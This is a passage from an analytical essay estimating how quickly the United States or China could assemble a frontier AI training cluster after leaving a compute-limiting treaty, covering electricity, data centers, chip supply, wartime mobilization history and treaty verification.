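| Total capacity, end of 2025 | 3,890 GW | about 1,300 GW |
| Electricity used in 2025 | 10.4 trillion kWh | about 4.2 trillion kWh |
| Peak demand | 1,551 GW in July 2026 | about 760 GW in July 2025 |
| Grid investment in 2025 | 640 billion yuan (about $90 billion) | roughly $100 billion |

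The Chinese figure for 2026 is the 4,160 GW total that ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%* gives for the end of October, minus the total at the end of 2025. Solar additions slowed sharply, to about 124 GW in ten months, according to pv magazine. Grid investment is rising, however. Everlyn and colleagues put the grid companies' planned investment for 2026 to 2030 at 5 trillion yuan, 40 percent more than in the previous five years.

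Data centers still use a small share of China's electricity. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka ve elektrikli araçlar Çin’in elektrik tüketimini artırdı*, they used 9.9 billion kWh in October 2026, up 37 percent from a year earlier. That was 1.1 percent of national consumption.

### Why new capacity is not firm power

China's power plants could in theory produce about 2.6 times the country's record demand, but demand can peak on a windless evening, when solar panels produce nothing. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of the year's output, according to China's State Council (2026).

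A project near Hohhot, Inner Mongolia's capital, has 360 MW of wind and solar capacity and a dedicated line to a computing cluster. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* reports that the project can deliver more than 700 million kWh a year, an average of about 80 MW, or 22% of its capacity. At that rate, a cluster drawing 140 MW around the clock would need about 630 MW of wind and solar capacity, plus batteries or a grid connection for calm nights.

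China's official reserve margin is much thinner than its total capacity suggests. The government's power plan sets a binding target for supply to exceed 1.1 times demand in 2030, and puts the 2025 ratio below 1.1. An energy official quoted by ITHome explains the target as a 10 percent margin at peak demand. The American grid operator PJM secured a 14.8 percent margin in its auction for 2027/28, below its 20 percent target, though the two countries calculate these margins differently.

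Goldman Sachs is more optimistic and forecasts about 400 GW of spare Chinese capacity by 2030, according to Mint. A 10 percent margin at the 2026 peak would be only about 155 GW, but even that would be more than a thousand times what the example cluster needs. Delivering the power to a particular site is harder. It requires a transmission line with enough capacity, a substation and power plants that can run when the cluster does.

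Western Inner Mongolia is unusually well placed to power data centers. Inner Mongolia as a whole has 117 GW of wind capacity and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal, according to Olcott and Wu. The western part has its own grid, and officials there have let some projects connect power plants directly to data centers. Water is scarcer and could limit cooling as the sites grow.

### East Data, West Compute

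In February 2022 Beijing launched "East Data, West Compute", a program to handle more of the eastern provinces' computing in places with cheap land and power. It named eight national hubs. Five are inland, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing, the two largest cities in the west. The other three surround Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong cities near Hong Kong.

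Irene and Nick argue in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that the slogan misdescribes where the chips are. A government research institute's 2025 data rank Hebei, next to Beijing, first for data centers, followed by the coastal provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu. They also think officials overrated cheap power, citing an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400 MW site. They add that skilled technicians are concentrated in the east.

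New construction fits the program better. More than half of China's data-center projects are now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF, and DeepSeek and Z.AI are each building sites of at least 1 GW there. Training can move inland more easily than services that must respond instantly. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centers, describes this division in The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*.

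Ulanqab has attracted the most attention. Its operating and planned data centers total about 12.5 GW, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), but only about 1.2 GW was online in 2025. A breakout soon after that could have used only the capacity already online.

### One network for the whole country

Beijing also wants to link data centers so that users can send work to whichever has spare capacity. A ministry plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect most public computing power by 2028. In October 2026 the party leadership and the State Council issued further guidelines for a national network. Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, with domestic suppliers providing at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips.

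Officials can already monitor much of China's computing power. By mid-2026, a monitoring system in Shenzhen covered 1.37 million petaFLOP/s (PFLOPS), about 72 percent of the national total for AI, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of an H100. If the government were planning a breakout, this inventory could save it weeks of asking companies what they had.

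At the end of 2025, the national platform could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power on demand, about 7 percent of the 1.59 million PFLOPS then installed, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A platform that can send separate jobs to many centers also can't necessarily run one job across all of them.

The links have improved, and data can now travel between any two of the eight hubs in about 20 milliseconds, according to Huanqiu (2026). But one of the 800-gigabit-per-second links that the industry ministry wants to install would still take 8 seconds to carry the 800-gigabyte exchange in the earlier example. If each step also includes 20 seconds of calculation, the chips would be idle for more than a quarter of the time.

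The network scientist Liu Yunjie claims much better results in an article translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. He writes that training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98 percent as efficient as training at a single site. It is unclear whether that would hold for a frontier run with 100,000 chips.

### Half-empty data centers

China had more than 500 AI computing centers in use by June 2026 and almost 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu. A research institute owned by the server maker Inspur estimates that the centers in use run at about 30 percent of their computing power on average. Government researchers calculated that the country's AI centers offered 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion.

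The unused 2.4 billion chip-hours equal about 274,000 chips idle all year. That total appears to be more than enough for the example cluster, but it comes to only about 550 chips per center if spread evenly over 500 centers. The statistic also seems to leave out much of the industry, because about 434,000 chips would provide 3.8 billion hours in a year, and Harithas estimated that China had 4.6 million.

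Local officials helped create the surplus. According to Huxiu, their superiors judge them by investment, racks and total computing speed, while AI companies care about the cost and usefulness of each hour of computing. Weaker chips also sit idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling, according to Liang (2026) in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*.

The best clusters are in heavy use. Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly any of the cards in its cloud servers were idle. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, below its target, mainly because it could not buy enough chips, according to the China Securities Journal.

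Only some of the unused capacity would therefore help a breakout. Empty halls with working power and cooling would help, because crews could install chips without waiting for a new building. Huxiu describes a new hall in western China, built for 100,000 domestic chips, that was less than 20 percent full. A state that had kept chips in storage could install them in a hall like this if the power supply and network are adequate.

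Small centers with mixed chips would contribute little to the training run. But once engineers had adapted existing models to the older chips, these centers could serve users, freeing better clusters for training.

By September 2026 China had 52 data centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). But 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips have less than 8 percent of the example cluster's peak speed. A site in Zhengzhou comes closer, with more than 100,000 AI cards, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). The number of cards is not enough to determine their speed or whether one training run could use them all.

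### Using more electricity to replace better chips

Abundant power lets Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by running more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips. The speeds below are for the same number format, and the power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates published in 2025.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
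|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one system | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS |
| Power of one system | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Systems needed for 100,000 PFLOPS | 556 | 334 |
| Chips | about 40,000 | about 128,000 |
| Total power, without site cooling | 81 MW | 187 MW |

The Huawei cluster needs 2.3 times as much power for the same peak speed. Over a 145-day run, the extra 106 MW would consume about 369 million kWh. At Ulanqab's price of 0.358 yuan per kWh, that electricity would cost roughly 132 million yuan, or $20 million, which is less than 1% of the $3 billion price of 100,000 H100s.

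Peak speed may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because software problems can leave them idle for longer. If they achieved 30 percent of their peak instead of 40, the cluster would need a third more chips and about 250 MW in total. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* reports a less favorable estimate from Goldman Sachs, in which Chinese chips deliver 10 to 30 percent of imported chips' computing power per watt and have two to four times the capital cost for the same computing power. At that efficiency, matching the Nvidia cluster would take 270 to 810 MW.

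Local governments also subsidize the extra electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers with domestic chips. Sites with foreign chips did not qualify. A 50 percent discount would reduce the Huawei cluster's electricity bill from 2.3 times an Nvidia cluster's to about 1.2 times. The subsidy makes domestic chips more attractive but does not increase the number that factories can make.

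### Where chips become the limit

SMIC's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while Chinese customers want more than 4.2 million, according to Huxiu. If all 2.6 million were Ascend 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems, the systems would draw about 3.8 GW. Cooling and other overhead, at the average rate for China's largest data centers, would raise the total to about 5 GW.

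Once China can connect more than about 5 GW of new AI sites a year, domestic chip production becomes the tighter limit. Filling Ulanqab's 12.5 GW alone would take about two and a half years of domestic output. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, and if Huxiu's figure counts them separately, a year's production would need only about 2.5 GW. Imported Nvidia chips would raise the limit if Washington and Beijing both allowed the sales.

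One breakout cluster is much smaller, with 128,000 Huawei chips. That is about 18 days of production at the higher count, or 36 days at the lower one, if the factories are running and the government takes every chip.

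## Whether authoritarian states adopt and mobilize technology faster

China's speed in building power plants and data centers has encouraged a broader belief that authoritarian states have an advantage in technology, but this belief conflates three abilities. Invention is creating something new to the world. Diffusion is spreading a new technology through the economy until ordinary firms and households use it. Concentration is moving money, equipment and people from many uses to one. A country can be good at one and poor at another. When the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, most of its households had no telephone.

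A breakout depends mostly on the state's ability to concentrate resources, because the state would be repeating, on a few very large clusters, a kind of training run that somebody had already completed. Much of the statistical research, however, is about the diffusion of technology, and a prominent study of AI under autocracy is about invention.

### Invention and the Chinese police

Economists have long argued that autocracies discourage invention, partly because a ruler can take whatever an inventor earns. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition in China is an exception, since the government wants it for surveillance. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, they used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts. They linked these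 records to the software that AI companies had registered.

Police agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. Places with unrest might differ from others, so the researchers also used weather, which affects whether people protest, and found similar results. Weather that usually encouraged protests had less effect on them in places where the police had already bought more of the technology.

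The contracts also helped the suppliers. A company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, two years after its first police contract in a place with above-median unrest. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts had a larger effect than contracts from other government offices in similar places, so connections with officials probably do not explain all of it.

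Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and they do not claim that repression is the main reason for Chinese AI's success. Their result has little bearing on a breakout, because police agencies could give companies data useful for facial recognition but do not have the chips a frontier training run needs.

### How fast technologies spread

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* covers 20 technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. It measures yearly growth in units per person and stops counting a technology once it is outdated. That growth averaged 4.26 percent.

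Countries adopted technology faster as they became more democratic. On a scale from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy, each point added about 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy would therefore add about 2 percentage points, or between 1 and 3 given the rounding in the published estimate.

International rivalry had a larger effect than typical differences in regime. When power was spread one standard deviation more evenly among states, adoption rose to 5.6 percent a year. Milner and Solstad argue that established companies lobby against technologies that threaten them, and that leaders resist this pressure when they fear falling behind other countries. The collapse of a compute treaty could give Washington and Beijing the same fear. But the model explains only about 9 percent of the variation in adoption, and they designed it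 to explain worldwide waves of adoption, not why one country adopts faster than another.

Autocracies may also adopt a technology faster once they see its benefits. Stier argues in *Internet diffusion and regime type* that the internet spread faster in democracies at first, but that autocracies adopted it at comparable rates once its economic benefits outweighed the political risk.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks observers overrate China because they look mainly at its inventions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that assessments of a country's technological leadership should give more weight to how well it spreads inventions across its economy. Ding's *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) compared the two abilities using international rankings, in which China averaged about 14th for innovation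 and about 47th for diffusion.

That gap matters for long-term growth, but much less for a single training run. Ding (2023) testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument was especially relevant to economic competition and less relevant to other ways AI could affect national security.

Figures for AI use do not follow regime type closely either. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 64 percent of working-age people used generative AI in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, and 61 percent in Singapore, where one party has governed since independence. The figures were 46 percent in Norway and 28 percent in the United States. Microsoft relied on data from its own products, so its method is a poor guide to use in China. A Chinese state survey reported 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population, but its survey answers are not directly comparable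 with Microsoft's usage records.

### How much output the powers turned to war

The Second World War is a better test of concentration, because six large powers with different political systems all tried to turn their economies to one purpose. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares their military spending as a share of national income. The last column below uses Harrison's output figures to express the increase in war spending over the two years as a percentage of the economy's initial size.

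| Power | Highest share | Largest two-year rise in the share | Added war spending, relative to initial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 61% in 1942 and 1943 | 44 points, 1940–42 | 23% |
| Japan | 76% in 1944 | 43 points, 1942–44 | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 55% in 1943 | 38 points, 1939–41 | 49% |
| United States | 45% in 1944 | 32 points, 1941–43 | 44% |
| Germany | 70% in 1943 | 29 points, 1939–41 | 33% |
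| Italy | 23% in 1941 | 15 points, 1939–41 | 14% |

The two democracies rank third and fourth by the rise in war spending as a share of the economy, behind the Soviet Union and Japan and ahead of Germany and Italy. The Soviet Union ranks first partly because its economy shrank by a third between 1940 and 1942, when Germany occupied much of its territory, so a given amount of war spending became a larger share of what remained. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov raise a related objection in *That is why Mark Harrison is “right and wrong”*, arguing that economic circumstances affected mobilization more than the political system did.

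Britain and the United States come first in the last column. This measure puts the Soviet Union at a disadvantage because it includes the losses from invasion, and gives the United States an advantage because it still had many unemployed workers in 1941. Neither measure isolates the effect of the political system. In the end, the size of the economy mattered more than the share devoted to the war. In 1943, 43 percent of American output was more than three times as much as 61 percent of Soviet output.

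The Soviet Union also had help from abroad. Harrison (1988) estimated in *Resource mobilization for World War II* that the Soviet war effort in 1943 used resources equal to 76 percent of the country's net national product. Net imports, mainly aid from North America, covered 18 of those 76 percentage points.

### Wealth and the Soviet exception

In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison (2004) combined data from both world wars to find out why some countries mobilized more than others. Across 20 wartime economies, prewar output per person explained about three-fifths of the variation in how well production held up or grew. Poor countries had many people on small farms who could not leave without reducing the food supply. They also lacked the railways, banks and officials needed to redirect resources.

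Harrison compared how far 14 countries shifted spending toward war in the first full year of fighting. Wealth, distance from the war and the Soviet command economy together explained more than four-fifths of the variation. The Soviet Union shifted resources several times faster than expected for its income level, which Harrison attributes to its economic system.

This is the best statistical evidence that command can speed up mobilization, but it depends on one country, the Soviet Union. No other power in the comparison had a Soviet-style economy, so the data cannot separate the effect of central planning from the effects of a huge invasion or a decade of preparation for war. The Soviet Union did not mobilize an unusual number of soldiers for its income.

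Japan also had a highly centralized economy, but it mobilized late and soon collapsed because the Allies had cut off its imports. Harrison (1998) concludes that detailed controls mattered less than keeping food, fuel and parts moving to the people who needed them when the economy was under stress.

### The dispute over democracies at war

Other scholars have compared how often democracies and autocracies win wars. In *Powerful Pacifists*, Lake (1992) argued that autocratic rulers take more wealth for themselves, which weakens their economies and their public support. He concluded that democracies could therefore devote more resources to a war and attract more allies.

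Dan Reiter and Allan Stam also found that democracies win more often. In their data on wars since 1816, democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started and dictatorships 60 percent. Among countries that were attacked, democracies won 63 percent and dictatorships 34 percent. But Reiter and Stam doubted that better mobilization was the reason. They argued that elected leaders start wars only when they expect to win, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative.

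They also reported that democracies at war did not have larger economies or more industrial production than non-democracies at war. Hungarian Conservative's *How Democracies and Autocracies Fight Wars* objects that they tested individual countries year by year instead of comparing the two sides in each war. This matters because a small democracy may have powerful allies.

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argued that regime type hardly affects who wins wars. Many democratic victories came against much weaker opponents or in alliances that included autocracies, such as the one between the Western Allies and Stalin. A later exchange among Desch, Reiter and others, published by the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF, did not settle the disagreement.

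Even if democracies win more wars, that would not show that they mobilize faster. A country can win because it chose a weak opponent or because a long war gave it time to catch up. The article *The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* argues that mobilization should hurt elected leaders more politically, since higher military spending often comes with lower social spending. A $3 billion training cluster would hardly require such a trade-off, because it would cost about 0.01 percent of American GDP and less than 0.02 percent of China's.

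### Where command saves time

An authoritarian government usually needs the agreement of fewer independent bodies than a democratic one. Suppose a project needs approval from five bodies, and each has a 90 percent chance of deciding on time. The chance that all five decide on time is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With two bodies, it is 81 percent. A government that can override all of them avoids this risk of delay, though it still has to wait for equipment.

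A state that controls credit and land can support a project before it has proved profitable. A state bank can lend to a factory that private investors consider too risky, and a city can clear the site while the loan is being arranged. Rulers whom voters cannot remove can also tolerate more waste. They can build ten sites to be sure of having five. Chinese local governments overbuilt solar factories in a similar way, though not as part of such a plan.

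Command was most useful to the Soviet Union in the first months after the German invasion in June 1941. Stalin gave a few men personal responsibility for urgent tasks. Beria handled weapons and ammunition, Malenkov aircraft and Molotov tanks. The government moved arms factories out of the path of the German army, and war production rose quickly. But Harrison's 1988 study also credits local managers and workers, who carried out much of the evacuation without permission from Moscow.

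### Where command loses time

Stalin's men could order more tanks, but no one properly balanced their competing demands or weighed them against civilian needs. By the end of 1941 the rest of the economy was in chaos, and shortages of steel, coal, electricity and housing threatened arms production. The Soviet government took about eighteen months to coordinate the whole war economy, roughly as long as the American government took to sort out the responsibilities of its competing war agencies.

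Authoritarian governments can also be badly divided. Under Hitler, Göring was responsible for aircraft, Funk for the civilian economy, General Thomas for military procurement, and Todt and then Speer for armaments. Speer never got control of labor. Harrison thought in 1988 that these divisions had left large reserves untouched, but his 1998 study argued that any slack was mainly wasteful use of resources within the arms industry. Britain ran most of its war economy through committees and mobilized a larger share of its income in two years than Germany did.

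Poor information is a more serious problem when officials are afraid to report failure. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong demanded enormous increases in grain and steel production. Officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tons, but later official figures put it at about 200 million. The state took grain from villages on the basis of the inflated reports and moved farm workers to steelmaking, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. By 1959, Mao's colleagues knew something was wrong, but he dismissed the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticizing the policy.

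Democracies make large mistakes too. In March 1942 American officers warned that the country would soon have tanks without guns and factories without materials. Germany had made a similar mistake in 1917 when it built munitions plants that had no coal or workers. Harrison's 2004 study describes the American error as a minor cost in a spending boom, while the German one helped to ruin a weaker economy. Rich countries can often absorb errors that poorer ones cannot, whatever their political systems.

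### From war economies to training clusters

These studies cannot determine whether the United States or China would be faster in a breakout. Harrison's main comparison covered only six powers, and the current race involves only two. The effects of wealth and political system are also hard to separate, because most rich countries in the historical data were democracies. China's income per person is about a third of the American level after adjusting for prices, but it is higher than the American level was in 1938. China no longer has so many subsistence farmers that a big industrial program would endanger its food supply.

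The threat each government perceives could matter more. A state that believed its rival was months from a decisive AI system would probably override more objections than one that expected a slow competition. If the US government felt more threatened than China's, it might accept measures it would reject in peacetime, and comparing the two countries' normal behavior would then be misleading.

Another difficulty is that Milner and Solstad counted telephones and tractors per person, but a country could have few AI users and still own the largest cluster in the world. Diffusion helps a breakout only indirectly, by producing electricians, network engineers and equipment suppliers that a government can call on. The cluster needs only a small share of a large economy's resources, while the war economies redirected between a fifth and three-quarters of national income to war.

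Nuclear weapons are a closer match for AI because they also required a few very large facilities and a small group of experts. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, put Beria in charge and had a bomb four years later. Soviet scientists had the American design from their spies, but they worked in a country that the war had devastated and first had to find much of their uranium, a shortage that central command did not make up for.

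## The two timelines compared, stage by stage

The historical record is not enough to rank the United States and China, but the breakout formula can show what would slow each of them down. It adds the time needed for the decision, the slowest of three preparations (chips, site and team) and the training run. As before, the example training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and takes 145 days (4.8 months) on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

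### The chips each country starts with

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Together these figures imply about 12.3 million in the United States and 1.7 million in China. Both stocks have probably grown since, so the ratio of about seven to one is more useful than the totals.

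The newsletter ChinaTalk got a higher figure for China in April 2026. The chip count in its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and its separate estimate from workloads both came to about 2.8 million. But Chinese companies were renting more than a third of that abroad, leaving less than 1.9 million in China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters suitable for frontier training. China could lose access to all of these in a breakout, because Washington could press the owners to cut off Chinese customers.

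Both countries have enough chips for the example run. Putting 500,000 chips on one job would take 4 percent of the United States' stock and 29 percent of China's. China's chips are also more scattered. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, around 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Low and high estimates

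The table gives low and high values in months for the three starting points: chips installed and monitored, chips in storage with the sites still standing, and chips destroyed. In the destroyed case, the chip factories survive but the state needs a new site. Values marked (m) come from a measured case, and the others are assumptions or calculations.

| Stage | Installed, US | Installed, China | Stored, US | Stored, China | Destroyed, US | Destroyed, China |
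|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.5 to 3 | 0.3 to 2 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.3 to 2 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.3 to 2 |
| Chips | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 3 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 6 (m) to 24 | 6 to 60 |
| Power and site | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 6 | 4 (m) to 36 | 3 to 24 (m) |
| Team | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 12 | 3 to 12 |
| Training run | 1.3 to 4.8 | 4.8 to 7.8 | 1.3 to 4.8 | 4.8 to 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 to 7.8 |
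| **Total** | **2.8 to 10.8** | **6.1 to 13.8** | **4.8 to 19.8** | **8.1 to 15.8** | **11.3 to 43.8** | **11.1 to 69.8** |

The fastest American decision takes ten working days, the time a supplier has to answer a top-priority order. The slowest allows time for rival companies to negotiate a voluntary agreement. The fastest Chinese decision is based on how quickly companies canceled their Nvidia orders in 2025, and the slowest allows time for bargaining.

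For new chips, the six-month figure is how long Meta waited for 10,000 of an older Nvidia model, and the 24-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate for a major upgrade to a chip plant. China could match the six months if its existing production lines were working, since the run needs at most 36 days of their output. Memory supply might still delay China, because Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. China's high value of 60 months assumes that it must build a new plant without ASML's best machines.

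The low site values assume an existing building. xAI turned one into the first Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished hall at Horinger. Whole buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. The high value for the United States is a three-year wait for grid upgrades.

The shortest American run uses 500,000 chips at 30 percent of their peak speed. The longest Chinese run uses a cluster the size of Horinger at the same 30 percent, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

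Only three of the values are measured, so the totals are too rough to predict dates, but they show where each country would be weak. If the chips are installed, the United States is faster in both the best and the worst case, although a slow American effort would lose to a fast Chinese one. If the chips are in storage, the American best case is shorter than the Chinese one, but the American worst case is longer. If the chips are gone, the best cases are almost equal, but China's worst case is much longer because it would be waiting for chips, while the United States would be waiting for power.

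The totals leave out any notice period. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest frontier data center took about that long to build. If the chips were already installed, the United States could finish the run before the four months ended.

### The stored-chip case in full

For stored chips, the totals follow from these four calculations:

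`US, low: 0.5 + max(3, 1, 2) + 1.3 = 4.8`

`US, high: 3 + max(6, 12, 6) + 4.8 = 19.8`

`China, low: 0.3 + max(3, 1, 2) + 4.8 = 8.1`

`China, high: 2 + max(6, 6, 6) + 7.8 = 15.8`

The high American value for the site, 12 months, assumes that the utility gave the site's power to other customers and that the operator needed that long to replace it. China's high value is lower because many of its data centers have powered halls that are partly empty. If the American site had kept its power, the slowest American total would fall to 13.8 months, two months less than China's slowest total.

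### Changing one input at a time

Suppose, as a central case, that the chips are in storage and that the decision takes 1.5 months in Washington and 1 month in Beijing. In both countries, it takes 4.5 months to install the chips, 3 months to get the site ready and 4 months to get the team ready. The United States trains on 500,000 chips at 30 percent of peak speed, and China trains on 100,000 at 40 percent.

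| Change to the central case | US, months | China, months | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 10.3 | US by 3.0 |
| Both countries use 100,000 chips | 10.8 | 10.3 | China by 0.5 |
| The American site needs 12 months to regain power | 14.8 | 10.3 | China by 4.5 |
| The required run is ten times larger | 18.7 | 53.1 | US by 34.4 |
| The required run is ten times smaller | 6.1 | 6.0 | almost equal |
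| Slowest American and fastest Chinese decision | 8.8 | 9.6 | US by 0.8 |

The American lead in the central case comes entirely from using more chips. A treaty that left each country with one cluster of 100,000 chips would remove that lead, and so would larger chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a sale of three million H200s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s. That would raise China's stock from 1.7 million chips to 4.7 million, and 500,000 chips would then be 11 percent of the stock.

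Surviving sites matter just as much. The United States loses its lead if restoring power takes more than 7.5 months, about as long as xAI took to get the first large cluster running at Colossus 2.

Faster orders alone do not put China ahead, because the American decision would have to take more than 4.5 months. Command could have a larger effect by concentrating chips. If Beijing brought 500,000 chips together without losing time, its total would fall to 6.8 months, half a month less than the American total. Beijing would need a site several times the size of Horinger, and companies would have to give up more than a quarter of the country's chips.

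### Lead times and a frontier that stands still

The tenfold larger run understates the difficulty of a long race, because bigger clusters also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year between planning and use:

| Investment in computing power | What the laboratory has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
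| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| about $3 billion | build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| about $30 billion | upgrade a chip plant | about 2 years |
| about $300 billion | build a new advanced chip plant | 4 to 5 years |

Chip plants take so long partly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines. Epoch AI also expects investors to expand in steps and check their returns before each one. It calculates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

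A government could proceed without waiting for returns, but it would still have to wait for the machines. The one-year estimate is also uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges that each step might add only four months instead of eight.

If a treaty froze frontier AI development, a state that broke the treaty would at first need only to match the last training run before it. A cluster for the example run costs about $3 billion, and both countries have built at that scale. Either country would face the longer lead times only when it tried to go further, and China would then be delayed more because it cannot buy the best chipmaking machines.

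Better algorithms would let a state start with less computing power. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for the same capability would fall tenfold in just over two years. That tenfold drop produces the near tie in the sensitivity test. After a little over four years, a state could match the old frontier with about $30 million of chips, which it could rent. In less than six years, the training run would fit under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft restricts research to prevent this, so the computing power needed might fall much more slowly.

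Existing models could shorten the work further. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause at a higher level of capability leaves less time for others to react, because good models help researchers build better ones. If both countries kept using their own best models under the treaty, the one with the better models would get more of this help.

### Deciding in Washington and Beijing

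The short decision times in the table hold only if nobody stops the project later. That is a reasonable assumption for the United States if the chips are already installed. Companies would probably comply while they sued, and the slow xAI pollution case suggests that the run could finish before a court stopped it. The New York and Texas pauses do not affect data centers already in operation, and Congress would matter only if the government needed new money.

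These opponents have far more opportunities in a three-year rebuild. Congress would have to fund it in several budgets, courts would have time to rule on permits, and governors could keep new sites from opening. Voters would also elect at least one new Congress before the run was finished, and that Congress might prefer to return to the treaty.

The Politburo can decide faster, but provinces and companies would have to carry out its decision. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) criticizes China's inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies. Bad information could waste more time than quick orders save. A cluster missing 30 percent of its planned chips would take two months longer to complete the run, while in the central case Beijing decides only about 15 days sooner. In a longer rebuild, Beijing would also have to keep the provinces from spreading the chips over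 many sites.

### A covert head start

A state might also finish some of the stages before it left the agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argues that China would sign an AI agreement intending to cheat. American law would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China, which is behind in models and chips, would also gain by continuing in secret while the United States slowed down.

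Dodge and Hochberg compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish. They add that arms control kept the United States from learning about restricted weapons while the Soviet Union went on studying them. They think AI is almost impossible to inspect because a model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign within hours, with no visible change in equipment. They would rather deny China chips and chipmaking tools.

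The draft by Scher and colleagues already addresses the point about inspection. Inspectors would check whether a cluster was training a new model or running an old one, and would not have to judge what a model was writing. To find hidden clusters, governments would combine chip sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues share the distrust and expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

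The evidence on smuggling gives both sides some support. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Hiding 15 percent of that median would be enough for the example run. But the trade also left traces in public records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Investigators could find that mismatch, though perhaps too late to stop a breakout.

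The claim about American obedience is also too simple, since xAI ran dozens of turbines without air permits. Even so, an American company with its government's help would find it harder than a Chinese one to hide a forbidden cluster, because employees, journalists and courts are freer to expose it in the United States.

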